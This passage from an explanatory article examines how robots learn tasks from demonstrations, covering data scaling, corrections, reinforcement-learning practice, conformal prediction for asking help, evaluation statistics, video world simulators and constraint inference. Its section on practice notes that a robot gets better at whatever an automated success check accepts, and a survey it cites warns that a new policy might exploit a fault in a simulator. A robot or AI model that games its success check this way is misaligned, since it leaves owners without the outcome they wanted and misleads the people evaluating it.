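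A robot trained by behaviour cloning might instead learn to go back and forth. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that this kind of teaching depends on both sides understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something as well as do the job. To a learner without that understanding, a pause or a repetition looks like part of the task. Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes its examples were chosen to be informative, and it learned more from such examples than a standard method did. An owner who doesn't know whether her robot makes that assumption should probably vary the scene and move naturally.

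Not everyone adapts when teaching. *Show or Tell?* (2020) studied people teaching each other in a cooperative game and found that most demonstrators played for the highest score. Even in the rounds where they scored less, it found no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to show its value. The tile experiment may have had a different result because a detour over harmless colours lost no points.

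### More demonstrations or more varied ones

An owner with ten minutes could record the same movement ten times or change something each time. The best-known evidence for changing something is a 2024 study by Lin, Hu and colleagues, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling removed about the same proportion of the remaining errors. Once there were enough demonstrations for each environment or object, adding more made little difference. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data for robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

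Those policies did not start from today's robot pretraining, so repetition may now stop helping at a different point. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0.5 on a few demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks. Average success was 33.5% with one demonstration, 56.3% with three and 78.1% with five, but success on some tasks fell before it rose. For example, success at putting a book in a rack was 37.3% with one demonstration, 26.7% with three and 89.3% with five. More demonstrations therefore don't always improve performance, at least when nobody has chosen them for what they add.

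The benefit of broader coverage was clearer when Kowshik and colleagues moved the objects. On three of the tasks, with objects displaced by up to 10 cm, a policy trained on one demonstration succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained on fifty. Unlike Lin and colleagues' work, this comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the number of demonstrations also changed.

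Someone teaching at home usually has only one kitchen, so most of the variety in environments has to come from the developer's data. She can still vary the objects, their positions and the light, as long as she does so within each task and doesn't create a new shortcut.

### What words and demonstrations add to each other

Words can rule out interpretations of a task that no correct demonstration can. In the room with balls and cubes of three colours, 8 possible tasks still remained after the teacher had gripped a ball of each colour. If she grips only the green ball and says "the colour doesn't matter", only two remain, which are gripping balls and gripping everything. If she adds "not the cubes", only gripping balls remains. Without the demonstration, "the colour doesn't matter" would leave three tasks, since she could also mean gripping only cubes.

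This calculation assumes that the robot understands "colour" as the teacher does. *Show or Tell?* tested teaching when teacher and learner don't see the same things. The mismatch impaired teaching by chat more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. When both teacher and learner saw everything, words for colour and shape made up 24% of what the chatting teachers wrote. With partial visibility, the share fell to 2%, and the teachers relied more on numbers and relational terms.

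These were people teaching people, but an owner and her robot also see a scene differently. She doesn't look through its wrist camera, and it may not know which glasses she calls "the good ones". When she points one out during a demonstration, she shows the robot what she means by the phrase, and by using the phrase she tells it that she chose that glass deliberately.

Any2Act provides the clearest measurement so far for robots. Its developers report that adding a demonstration to the instruction roughly quadrupled its success on new tasks, provided that the demonstration and the instruction agreed.

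### Correcting the robot

A teacher can't foresee every difference that will matter, so it may be quicker to let the robot fail and then correct it. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) combines one demonstration with such corrections for tasks like turning a key in a lock. The demonstrator guides the arm by hand while the robot records forces, positions and images.

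The software keeps the sequence of contacts and discards the exact path. It divides the recording into phases in which the gripper moves freely, slides along a surface, follows a straight guide or turns about an axis. Each phase ends when the robot makes or breaks a contact, or opens or closes its gripper. The rule for a latch could then be "slide until something blocks the way", which also works for a longer latch.

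One demonstration often leaves the type of phase unclear. A straight movement could follow a groove or cross a flat surface, and an experienced demonstrator may touch the sides too lightly to show which. To find out without taking any more of the teacher's time, the robot repeats the movement and pushes sideways halfway through. If something blocks the push, the robot is in a groove; otherwise, it is on a surface.

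After one demonstration on an orange insertion puzzle, the robot solved that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all 30 attempts. A method that moved the recorded path along with the object solved the orange puzzle nine times out of ten and never solved the others.

In the lock experiment, two corrections enabled the robot to turn a lock it had not learned on. It had learned on one lock and turned it in all 20 attempts, but failed in all 20 on another that was taller and looked different. The break in contact expected after the key slipped into the hole did not occur, so the robot asked for help. A person guided the key to the keyhole, and Li and Brock added this movement to the policy. The robot then succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, the key caught on the edge of the hole. After a further correction showed the robot how to wiggle the key, it succeeded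 in all 20.

Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The group also tuned force limits and thresholds for different objects, put textured stickers on some of them to help the cameras, and demonstrated the grasp again for each latch. The method does not suit writing, where the goal is the shape of the movement, or tasks that involve soft materials and continuous contact, such as peeling.

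These corrections mostly concern how to do the task. The robot can detect from a missing contact that the key has not gone in. But if it turns the key in a lock the owner wanted left alone, every expected contact occurs and nothing prompts it to ask for help.

### Letting the robot practise

Practice can replace some of the corrections. The study by Kowshik and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University starts from π0.5, which failed every attempt at the same ten simulated tasks without a demonstration. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised its success rate to 33.5%. At this stage the robot usually approached the right objects in the right order, but it fumbled grasps and could not recover.

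The robot then practised by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It received −1 for each block of movements until the task was complete, so finishing sooner earned a higher total. One network learned from these rewards to estimate how promising a movement was. A second, small network learned to adjust the movements that the fine-tuned policy proposed. Because successes were rare at first, the training program drew an extra fifth of its examples from successful attempts.

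Average success rose to 91.2%. It was 39.0% when the robot only imitated its own successful attempts, apparently because that mostly repeated movements it could already make. Without the initial demonstration, practice achieved nothing, because the robot never came across a success to learn from.

On a real two-armed robot, practice raised success from 40% to 67% for putting blocks in containers, and from 27% to 80% for putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate. Practising the second task took five to six hours. Each figure comes from 15 attempts, and the group that developed the method also ran the tests.

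Practice made the robot reliable mainly in situations close to the demonstration.

| Change in the simulated tasks | After one demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten tasks) | 33.5% | 91.2% |
| Reworded instruction (ten tasks) | 34.7% | 90.2% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm (three tasks) | 6.4% | 35.6% |
| Same kind of object, different shape (four tasks) | 6.3% | 29.0% |
| Two objects exchange places (five tasks) | 0% | 0% |
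| A different kind of object (one task) | 0% | 2% |

The result for different shapes averages very unequal cases. The robot handled a new bowl 90.7% of the time, because a similar grasp worked, but succeeded less than 3% of the time on the two tasks with soup tins. As with OpenVLA, the policy may have hardly used the instruction, since it succeeded with reworded instructions but failed with swapped objects.

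The robot also never learned to load a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and close it, a task about twice as long as most of the others. Kowshik and colleagues leave this task out of the 89.3% average they give for their kitchen benchmark. Including it would lower the average to 67%.

Better-planned practice overcame some of these limits. The researchers moved the objects by up to 5 cm at first, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, widening the range once the robot's success rate passed 60%. With two coffee pots displaced by up to 10 cm, success rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, almost as high as with fifty demonstrations. On the task with two tins, it rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%. Kowshik and colleagues conclude that the robot still cannot learn new grasps and strategies this way, and they leave open whether each distinct way of doing a task needs its own demonstration.

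To practise, a robot also needs a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. In a simulator, a program can check where every object ended up. That check becomes part of the specification, and the robot gets better at producing whatever the check accepts. If it accepts a knife lying on top of the doughnut, practice won't teach the robot to put them side by side.

### Asking before acting

A robot that asked about everything would save its owner little work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask.

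Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next actions as multiple-choice answers, including "none of these", and gives each a probability, say 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.38 for the metal one and 0.12 for "none of these".

To decide how low a probability can be before the robot discards an answer, the developers use past cases in which they know the right answer. For each case they compute the score 1 − f, where f is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With N cases and an acceptable error rate of ε, they sort the scores and take the one at position

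⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Both bowls survive, so it asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that answer 0.93, only one answer would have survived and the robot would have acted without asking.

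The surviving answers are guaranteed to include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that it could just as well have come anywhere among them. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the threshold then becomes more lenient and the robot asks more often.

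The 90% is an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks. If it asks in 80 cases out of 100, all ten permitted errors could fall among the 20 in which it acts alone. Half of its unassisted actions could then be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. The errors could also be concentrated in one household with unusual habits.

KnowNo chooses among answers in words, but a policy trained on demonstrations produces continuous movements. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to such policies by putting a range around each predicted movement and asking the teacher for help when the range becomes too wide. Each time the teacher shows the right movement, the program widens the range if the movement fell outside it and narrows it slightly if it fell inside. If the range is meant to contain the right movement 90%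 of the time, the program widens it nine times as much after a miss as it narrows it after a hit, so the changes balance when one movement in ten falls outside. The guarantee no longer requires new cases to resemble old ones, but it applies to the long-run average, so it offers little protection in the first few attempts after something changes.

With any of these methods, a robot that is confident in the wrong reading will not ask. Suppose the owner demonstrates putting a wine glass in the top rack of the dishwasher because it is fragile. If the robot gives a probability of 0.95 to "all glasses go in the top rack", it rules out every other answer and starts loading without asking. Calibration would lower its confidence only if the past cases contained enough similar mistakes. A robot that does ask may still leave out the right answer. With the same threshold of 0.25, it would ask the owner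 of the keepsake mug whether she meant all mugs or everything on the table.

The owner can't correct a misunderstanding she hasn't noticed. When the robot puts three wine glasses in the top rack, its behaviour fits both her rule and the wrong one. If it later puts a heavy tumbler there and she moves the tumbler down, the robot could conclude either that tumblers go below or that the top rack was full. To expose the misunderstanding earlier, she would have to hand the robot a tumbler on the first day, but she would only think to do that if she already suspected what it had got wrong.

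## Can anyone predict what the robot will do before it acts?

The manufacturer of a robot that only shelves mugs can test it on mugs and shelves before selling it. A robot that learns from a prompt has no fixed list of tasks, and the owner chooses the task after the manufacturer has finished testing. What the robot does depends on the combination of task, demonstration and scene. Testing 100 tasks, with five demonstrations of each, in 20 scenes would mean trying 10,000 combinations, and the owner may still ask for a task that wasn't tested.

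Once someone has chosen a task for the robot, there is little time to test it. When Skild AI taught S1 to pot a plant, it began recording the demonstration 22 minutes after the soil, pot and plant arrived. The robot was at work 11 minutes after recording began and five minutes after it ended. The company's long tasks take up to ten minutes, so even one full practice run might not have fitted into those five minutes. Any forecast would have had to come from tests on other tasks, a very fast simulation, or the judgement of the people in the room.

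### How many trials it takes

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

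| Attempts without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot makes n attempts without a failure, and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. If each attempt takes ten minutes, 3,000 attempts would take 500 hours.

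Published tests are usually far smaller. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid robot attempted seven manipulation tasks five times each, without fine-tuning for them. It succeeded every time on five of the tasks, including closing a laptop, but five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The overall success rate also depends on which tasks are included. The robot succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts (89%), but adding an eighth task, at which it failed every time, lowers this to 31 of 40 (78%).

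*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, runs 100 attempts per task and gives a 95% interval for each result. Even so, a policy that succeeds in 50 of them could have a true success rate from about 40% to 60%.

Automation can make larger tests practical. In *AutoEval* (2025), a classifier detects from camera images whether the robot succeeded, a second policy puts the objects back, and the software calls a person if something goes wrong. But the second policy needs demonstrations and the classifier needs example images of success and failure, so this method is better suited to a task that a laboratory will test for weeks than to one that an owner has just thought of.

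All these limits hold only if the test attempts are a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet. Suppose the manufacturer sees no failures in 3,000 attempts with ceramic mugs, but one in ten of the owner's mugs is smooth steel and always slips out of the gripper. Her robot fails 10% of the time, even though the manufacturer's calculation was correct for ceramic mugs. With a promptable robot, nobody can draw a fair sample of future tasks, because the owners haven't chosen them yet.

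### Predicting which policy or condition is worse

Because failure rates are hard to measure, many researchers ask the easier question of whether one policy is better than another. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and instructions, then ran two policies from the same starting position without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. Hiding the names was important because several of the researchers had helped develop π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest of the seven policies.

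To turn 612 such comparisons into a ranking, the group had to allow for differences in difficulty. If a task is so easy that both policies nearly always succeed, a comparison reveals little about which is better. RoboArena's statistical model therefore sorts tasks into several types and counts a win for policy A as a case in which A succeeds and B fails. For one type of task,

p(A beats B) = s_A (1 − s_B)

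where s_A and s_B are the two policies' chances of success on that type. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, A beats B 40% of the time and B beats A 10% of the time. If they are 0.99 and 0.96, the figures are about 4% and 1%, so most comparisons do not separate the two. The program estimates the abilities and difficulties together, using only the evaluators' choices.

To check the result, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 rollouts in total. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this full set more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favoured RoboArena somewhat, since the full set used RoboArena's own tasks. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one condition, such as the camera angle, because evaluators change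 all the conditions at once between comparisons.

Predictive red teaming edits images to isolate single conditions without running the robot in them. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on two policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. One policy's success rate fell to about 10% when the researchers changed the height of the table, but hardly changed when a person stood close to it. Someone who knew only that the demonstrations varied the objects' positions might well have predicted the opposite.

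Their program, RoboART, starts with camera images from ordinary attempts and has an image generator change one thing, such as the lighting. It produces about 100 edited images for each condition. For every image o, the policy computes an internal list of numbers φ(o), and RoboART measures how far this is from the list for an ordinary image oᵢ:

distance = 1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. RoboART averages this distance over the few most similar ordinary images and flags the edited image if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that RoboART flags about 35% of ordinary images, matching the known failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images that RoboART does not flag. If it flags 90 of 100 images with a raised table, the prediction is 10%.

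Majumdar and colleagues compared RoboART's predictions with more than 500 real attempts in twelve conditions. The correlation between the predicted and the real ranking of conditions was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ranking can help developers decide where to collect more demonstrations. After about 100 were added in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance, success there rose between twofold and sevenfold. RoboART can't detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier mug that looks the same. It also examines only the first moment of each attempt.

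**Running the policy in a generated video.** A video simulator also covers the rest of the attempt. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, another Google DeepMind study, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings. The generator takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next planned positions, and produces the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next movement, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

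The group compared eight versions of its own policy in the simulator and on real robots, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and found that the simulator ranked them accurately. The group then edited the scenes, predicted how the changes would affect the best policy, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. The simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would harm performance the least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The real tests confirmed this order.

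The group ran more than 1,600 real attempts across its two sets of tests. All the policies took verbal instructions, so the results do not show whether the simulator could predict how a robot would respond to a demonstration.

### From a ranking to a failure rate

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be badly wrong about how often they fail. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time in reality, but 45%, 30% and 15% of the time in the simulator. The ranking is correct and the linear correlation is 1, but the best policy fails 55% of the time in the simulator and only 10% of the time in reality.

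RoboLab's comparison with RoboArena has a similar limit. Yang and colleagues found that four policies ranked in the same order on both, but the linear correlation was only 0.68. This is partly because RoboArena publishes relative ratings, as in chess, instead of success rates, so the comparison could not confirm RoboLab's percentages.

RoboART predicts success rates. Its predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of measuring a success rate with about 20 attempts. Noise could explain errors of this size in a single condition, but the average error it produces is only about 10 points at most, so it could explain the 10-point average but not the 19-point one.

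The Veo simulator underestimated robots' real success rates, but other simulators have overestimated them. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot. A common cause of overestimates is what *ProWorld* (2026) calls an "interaction hallucination", where, for example, the gripper misses a mug but the generated video shows it lifting the mug anyway. This may happen because most robot recordings show successful attempts, in which the gripper does lift the object.

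Papers on newer simulators report closer agreement, but the simulators don't all predict the same thing. In ProWorld and *PlayWorld* (2026), as in the Veo study, the policy reacts to the generated images. The simulators in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) receive a complete sequence of movements that the policy has already chosen, so they predict what those movements will cause, not which movements the robot will choose.

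| Study | What it compared | Does the policy react to the generated images? | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy in changed scenes, real robot | Yes | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Varied policies, 20 real and 50 simulated attempts each | Yes | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks, real robot | Yes | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies in 90 sessions each, real robots | No | 0.98 |
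| *DreamTrue* | Four policies on three tasks, physics simulator | No | 0.94 (ranks only) |

Each figure comes from the group that built the simulator. The highest correlation with real robots, 0.98, comes from a simulator that already had the robot's movements, which removes much of the uncertainty about a new task.

*DreamTrue* also measures how far the predicted success rates are from the true ones. Its simulator reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. A line fitted to the predictions of the earlier simulators shows where they went wrong:

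predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

The line gives 91% for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, which is nearly right, but 18% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. Such simulators are most misleading about policies that usually fail, and a robot attempting something far from its training is likely to fail most of the time. Even the improved average error of 7.1 points is far too large to confirm a failure rate of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

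Running many attempts in simulation does not solve this problem. Suppose a robot drops one mug in a hundred in a real kitchen, but the simulator shows every mug reaching the shelf safely. The manufacturer could run 3,000 simulated attempts without a failure and conclude that the robot fails less than 0.1% of the time. That would be correct for the simulator, but the failure rate in the kitchen would be ten times that limit.

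*GigaWorld-1* (2026), which sets out how to build such simulators, says they should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their pattern of risks. But its central measure is the correlation between real and simulated success, which can be high even when the simulated success rates or pattern of risks are wrong. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that gets into new situations or exploits a fault in the simulation.

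### Predicting which wrong thing it will do

A robot's success rate doesn't show how it fails. An owner might accept a robot that leaves the mug on the table once in twenty attempts, but not one that puts it on a hot stove equally often. Developers seldom describe failures in enough detail to distinguish such cases. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) notes that studies report success rates more often than they describe failures, although novice users might find descriptions of failures useful.

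Video simulators can give people some idea of what a robot will do, because they can watch it act in simulation first. In one Veo scene, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana instead. Choromanski and colleagues found that a significant share of the simulated failures with unfamiliar objects happened this way, with the policy moving towards a more familiar object. An owner who knew this could remove the banana before giving the instruction.

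The group also searched for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes in which the hazard is clear only from the image and the instruction together, then running the policy in the simulator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. These were selected examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how many dangers the simulator would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The researchers also report that objects sometimes appear spontaneously in the generated videos, and that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate.

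In a broader comparison for *PlayWorld*, people sorted real and simulated attempts by how they failed, and the two distributions were similar. This is closer to what an owner needs than a success rate, but it doesn't identify which attempts will fail or how. If both the simulator and the robot drop the mug in 10% of attempts and miss it in another 10%, the next attempt could still be a drop, a miss or a success.

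Records of real or simulated tests can also reveal habits that success rates don't show. RoboLab automatically logs collisions, drops and grasps of the wrong object. In one attempt counted as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug too early and missed the bin. RoboArena uses a language model to summarise each policy's strengths and weaknesses, and links each claim to supporting videos. These summaries can alert an owner to a common weakness, such as confusing left and right, but only if the evaluators happened to test for it.

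Some robots use a world action model, which predicts a video of what will happen. A person or a program could check that video before the arm moves, and stop the robot if the gripper is shown closing on the wrong object. *ManipScope* proposes checking whether the predicted video already contains the wrong target, and whether it changes when the instruction does. The benchmark also allows for cases in which the video shows the right object but the robot's movements don't follow it, and checking the video alone would miss those failures.

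### Do people know what their robot has learned?

The person who recorded the demonstration knows what she meant by it, but to predict the result she also has to know what the robot learned from it. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) describes teaching as a process in which people choose the next demonstration according to what they believe the robot can already do. If that belief is wrong, they may stop too early or repeat what the robot has already learned.

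Few experiments test these beliefs directly, and most are small. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught dance moves to a robot that responded in words after each demonstration. Nine of the eleven participants thought they had taught well. Five said the robot's responses had made them think it understood, until it made mistakes. Four partly blamed themselves for the failures, saying, for example, that they might have skipped a move.

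A robot's polite acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that it has understood. This problem could get worse as language models make robots more fluent, because a robot can describe a task correctly while its policy makes it do something else.

More informative feedback can help. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) used a robot that looked towards the places where it might put an object. Participants had to teach it two rules: objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The robot started with a strong prior for the nearest bin, which fitted the first rule but contradicted the second.

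Participants who understood the robot's gaze were better at recognising that it had learned the first rule with this feedback than without it. The study reports no such effect for the second rule, but only nine participants appear to have understood the gaze, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the second rule matters more for an owner with unusual wishes, because in that case the robot's prior conflicts with the demonstration.

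In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot demonstrated its behaviour, and people then predicted what it would do in new situations. A program chose demonstrations that differed strongly from its estimate of what people would predict. People who saw these demonstrations made better predictions on difficult tests than people who saw other demonstrations, but worse predictions on easy ones. The researchers suggest that the first few examples may have been too surprising to understand. A manufacturer that shows customers only its robot's strangest failures might therefore leave them worse at predicting its ordinary behaviour.

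*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) comes closest to an owner's situation, since its 26 participants taught a robot and tried to predict its actions and goal. But they were university staff and students, and 85% rated their robotics experience at least 4 out of 7.

All five studies predate the robots that now learn from a single prompt. Someone watching a simple robot in a maze can work out its rule from a few moves, but a pretrained policy's behaviour also depends on hundreds of thousands of hours of other people's recordings. Experiments on whether ordinary owners can predict what such a policy will do are hard to find. A simple experiment would have people record a demonstration, show them a changed scene, and ask what the robot will do there before it starts.

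### Does scale make behaviour more predictable?

Skild AI says the improvement in its robots with more training data is "predictable". In its own tests, success on unseen tasks rose steadily as training data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. If the trend continues, the company can estimate how well its next model will perform before training it. A better model may also behave more consistently, because broader training leaves fewer situations unfamiliar to it.

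RoboLab provides some evidence for this. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 90–100% of attempts under four kinds of unusual lighting. The much weaker π0 succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light, 7% in coloured light, and none under strong shadows or overexposure. An owner would find π0.5 easier to predict. But the two models also differ in design, and π0.5 still fell to 60% when the wrist camera moved, which nobody could have predicted from its average success rate.

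The opposing view is that individual failures remain as hard to foresee as before, even as average performance rises. The Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes between what a policy has shown it can do and how reliably it does it in deployment. An average can also improve while performance on single tasks gets worse. When Kowshik and colleagues gave π0.5 three demonstrations instead of one, its average improved but it became worse at putting a book in a rack. They varied the number of demonstrations, not the amount of pretraining, but an average over tasks can hide a decline on one task in either case.

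As failures become rarer, testers have fewer of them to study. If a robot fails 20% of the time, 20 attempts produce about four failures, which may reveal a pattern. If it fails 1% of the time, there is about an 80% chance that 20 attempts will produce none. The robot is much better, and a guess that its next attempt will succeed is nearly always right, but testers know less about what it will do when it fails.

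Much of the disagreement depends on who needs the forecast. Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, each doing one job a day with a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the company can expect about 100 a day, usually between 80 and 120. It can plan repairs and insurance without knowing which robots will fail.

The owner of one robot cannot use the average in this way. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every robot fails at random once in a hundred jobs, or that robots always fail in one household's kitchen out of a hundred. The company's average would be the same in both cases. Even the company's forecast could be wrong if failures have a common cause. For example, a popular brand might change the shape of its mugs, causing thousands of robots to misjudge the handle on the same morning.

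Skild AI's trend would be more useful to owners if the company also published forecasts for individual tasks. Before trying a new task, the company could write down how often it expects S1 to succeed and what it expects the robot to do after a failure. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show whether the robot's behaviour is becoming more predictable or only more successful.

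## What limits harm when the demonstration says nothing about the danger?

A successful demonstration shows a safe way to do a task, but it seldom shows what the robot must not do. Suppose an owner records herself filling a mug from a bottle of water, and a week later a similar bottle of bleach is in the same place. A robot that accepts substitutes, as S1 did when it watered a plant from a cup, might fill the mug with bleach. The recording doesn't rule this out, because there was no bleach in the kitchen when she made it.

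### Prohibitions that leave a trace

Some prohibitions can be inferred from a demonstration. If the teacher takes a long way round when a shorter path was open, she probably had a reason to avoid the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation called constraint inference. The method assumes that the teacher's goal is already known, such as reaching the shelf quickly, and searches for the prohibitions that best explain why she didn't pursue it in the most obvious way.

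If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability that the teacher takes an allowed path ξ is

P(ξ | C) = e^{R(ξ)} / Z(C)

R(ξ) is the total reward of the path, and Z(C) is the sum of e^{R} over all the paths that C allows. Forbidden paths have zero probability. Forbidding a high-reward path makes Z(C) much smaller, which raises the probability of every remaining path. The best explanation is therefore the prohibition that removes the paths with the greatest total probability without removing any that the teacher took.

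For example, a robot might have three ways to carry a full mug to the shelf. The shortest goes over a laptop, a slightly longer one goes around it, and a very long one goes past the stove.

| Route | Reward | Nothing forbidden | Laptop route forbidden | Stove route forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | −1 | 73.1% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Around the laptop | −2 | 26.9% | 99.8% | 26.9% |
| Past the stove | −8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

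The owner carries the mug around the laptop. She is 3.7 times as likely to do this if the laptop route is forbidden as if nothing is, and three such demonstrations are about 51 times as likely. Forbidding the stove route raises the probability of her choice by less than 0.1%, because she would hardly ever go that way anyway. She may care just as much about keeping the mug away from the stove, but her demonstrations contain almost no evidence of it.

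The demonstration gives no evidence about whether bleach is forbidden. None of the possible paths in the recorded scene involves a bottle of bleach, so forbidding bleach doesn't change Z(C). More demonstrations in the same scene wouldn't give any either.

Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect in a simulated grid where the demonstrator had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, their program identified several of the true prohibitions, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move nobody heading for that goal would make. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. From these recordings, the program inferred that there was an obstacle, but it also marked three harmless squares as forbidden.

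A robot can easily infer too many prohibitions, especially from one demonstration. If it can consider any combination of prohibitions, the best explanation is that everything the teacher didn't do is forbidden, because that leaves only her path. Scobee and Sastry's program avoids this by adding one simple prohibition at a time and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. When it had fewer than ten demonstrations and kept going for very small improvements, many of the prohibitions it inferred were false. The program also can't learn a prohibition that any demonstration violates. If the owner lifts the mug over the laptop even once, the program will treat that route as allowed.

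Newer methods need less information to start with. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, infer limits directly from video with depth measurements. Their software tracks points on the objects and works out how close one object may come to another and how far it may tilt. A limit on distance has the form

‖p − c‖ ≥ θ

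where p is a tracked point, c is the centre of the obstacle and θ is the clearance inferred from the demonstration. The software assumes that the demonstrator moved about as efficiently as the limits allowed. It discards any limit that no demonstrated path touched, so a danger that the demonstrator never came near drops out here as well.

In simulation, a robot arm used the inferred limits to carry a cup past an obstacle 1,000 times. It stayed within the limits and avoided the obstacle every time. With two competing methods, the arm stayed within the same limits in only about 64% of trials but still avoided the obstacle in 97–98%, so most violations meant passing closer to the obstacle than the demonstrator had, without hitting it. Qiu and colleagues tested real robots on tasks that included pouring from a cup and putting a hammer on a shelf, working from videos of people doing them. All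 five or six attempts at each task succeeded, but so few attempts can't rule out a high failure rate.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) describe a program that learns how the robot moves, then generates paths near the demonstrated one that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator passed up these paths, the program treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. The robot never has to break a rule to learn it. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation, and because the generated paths stay near the demonstration, they contain no information about dangers elsewhere in the room.

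A robot can also ask for more revealing demonstrations. The program in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses start and end points so that the teacher's path between them should reveal where the unknown limits are. It located obstacles more accurately than a program that chose the points at random. This helps only if the teacher has time for several demonstrations and the hazard is already in the room.

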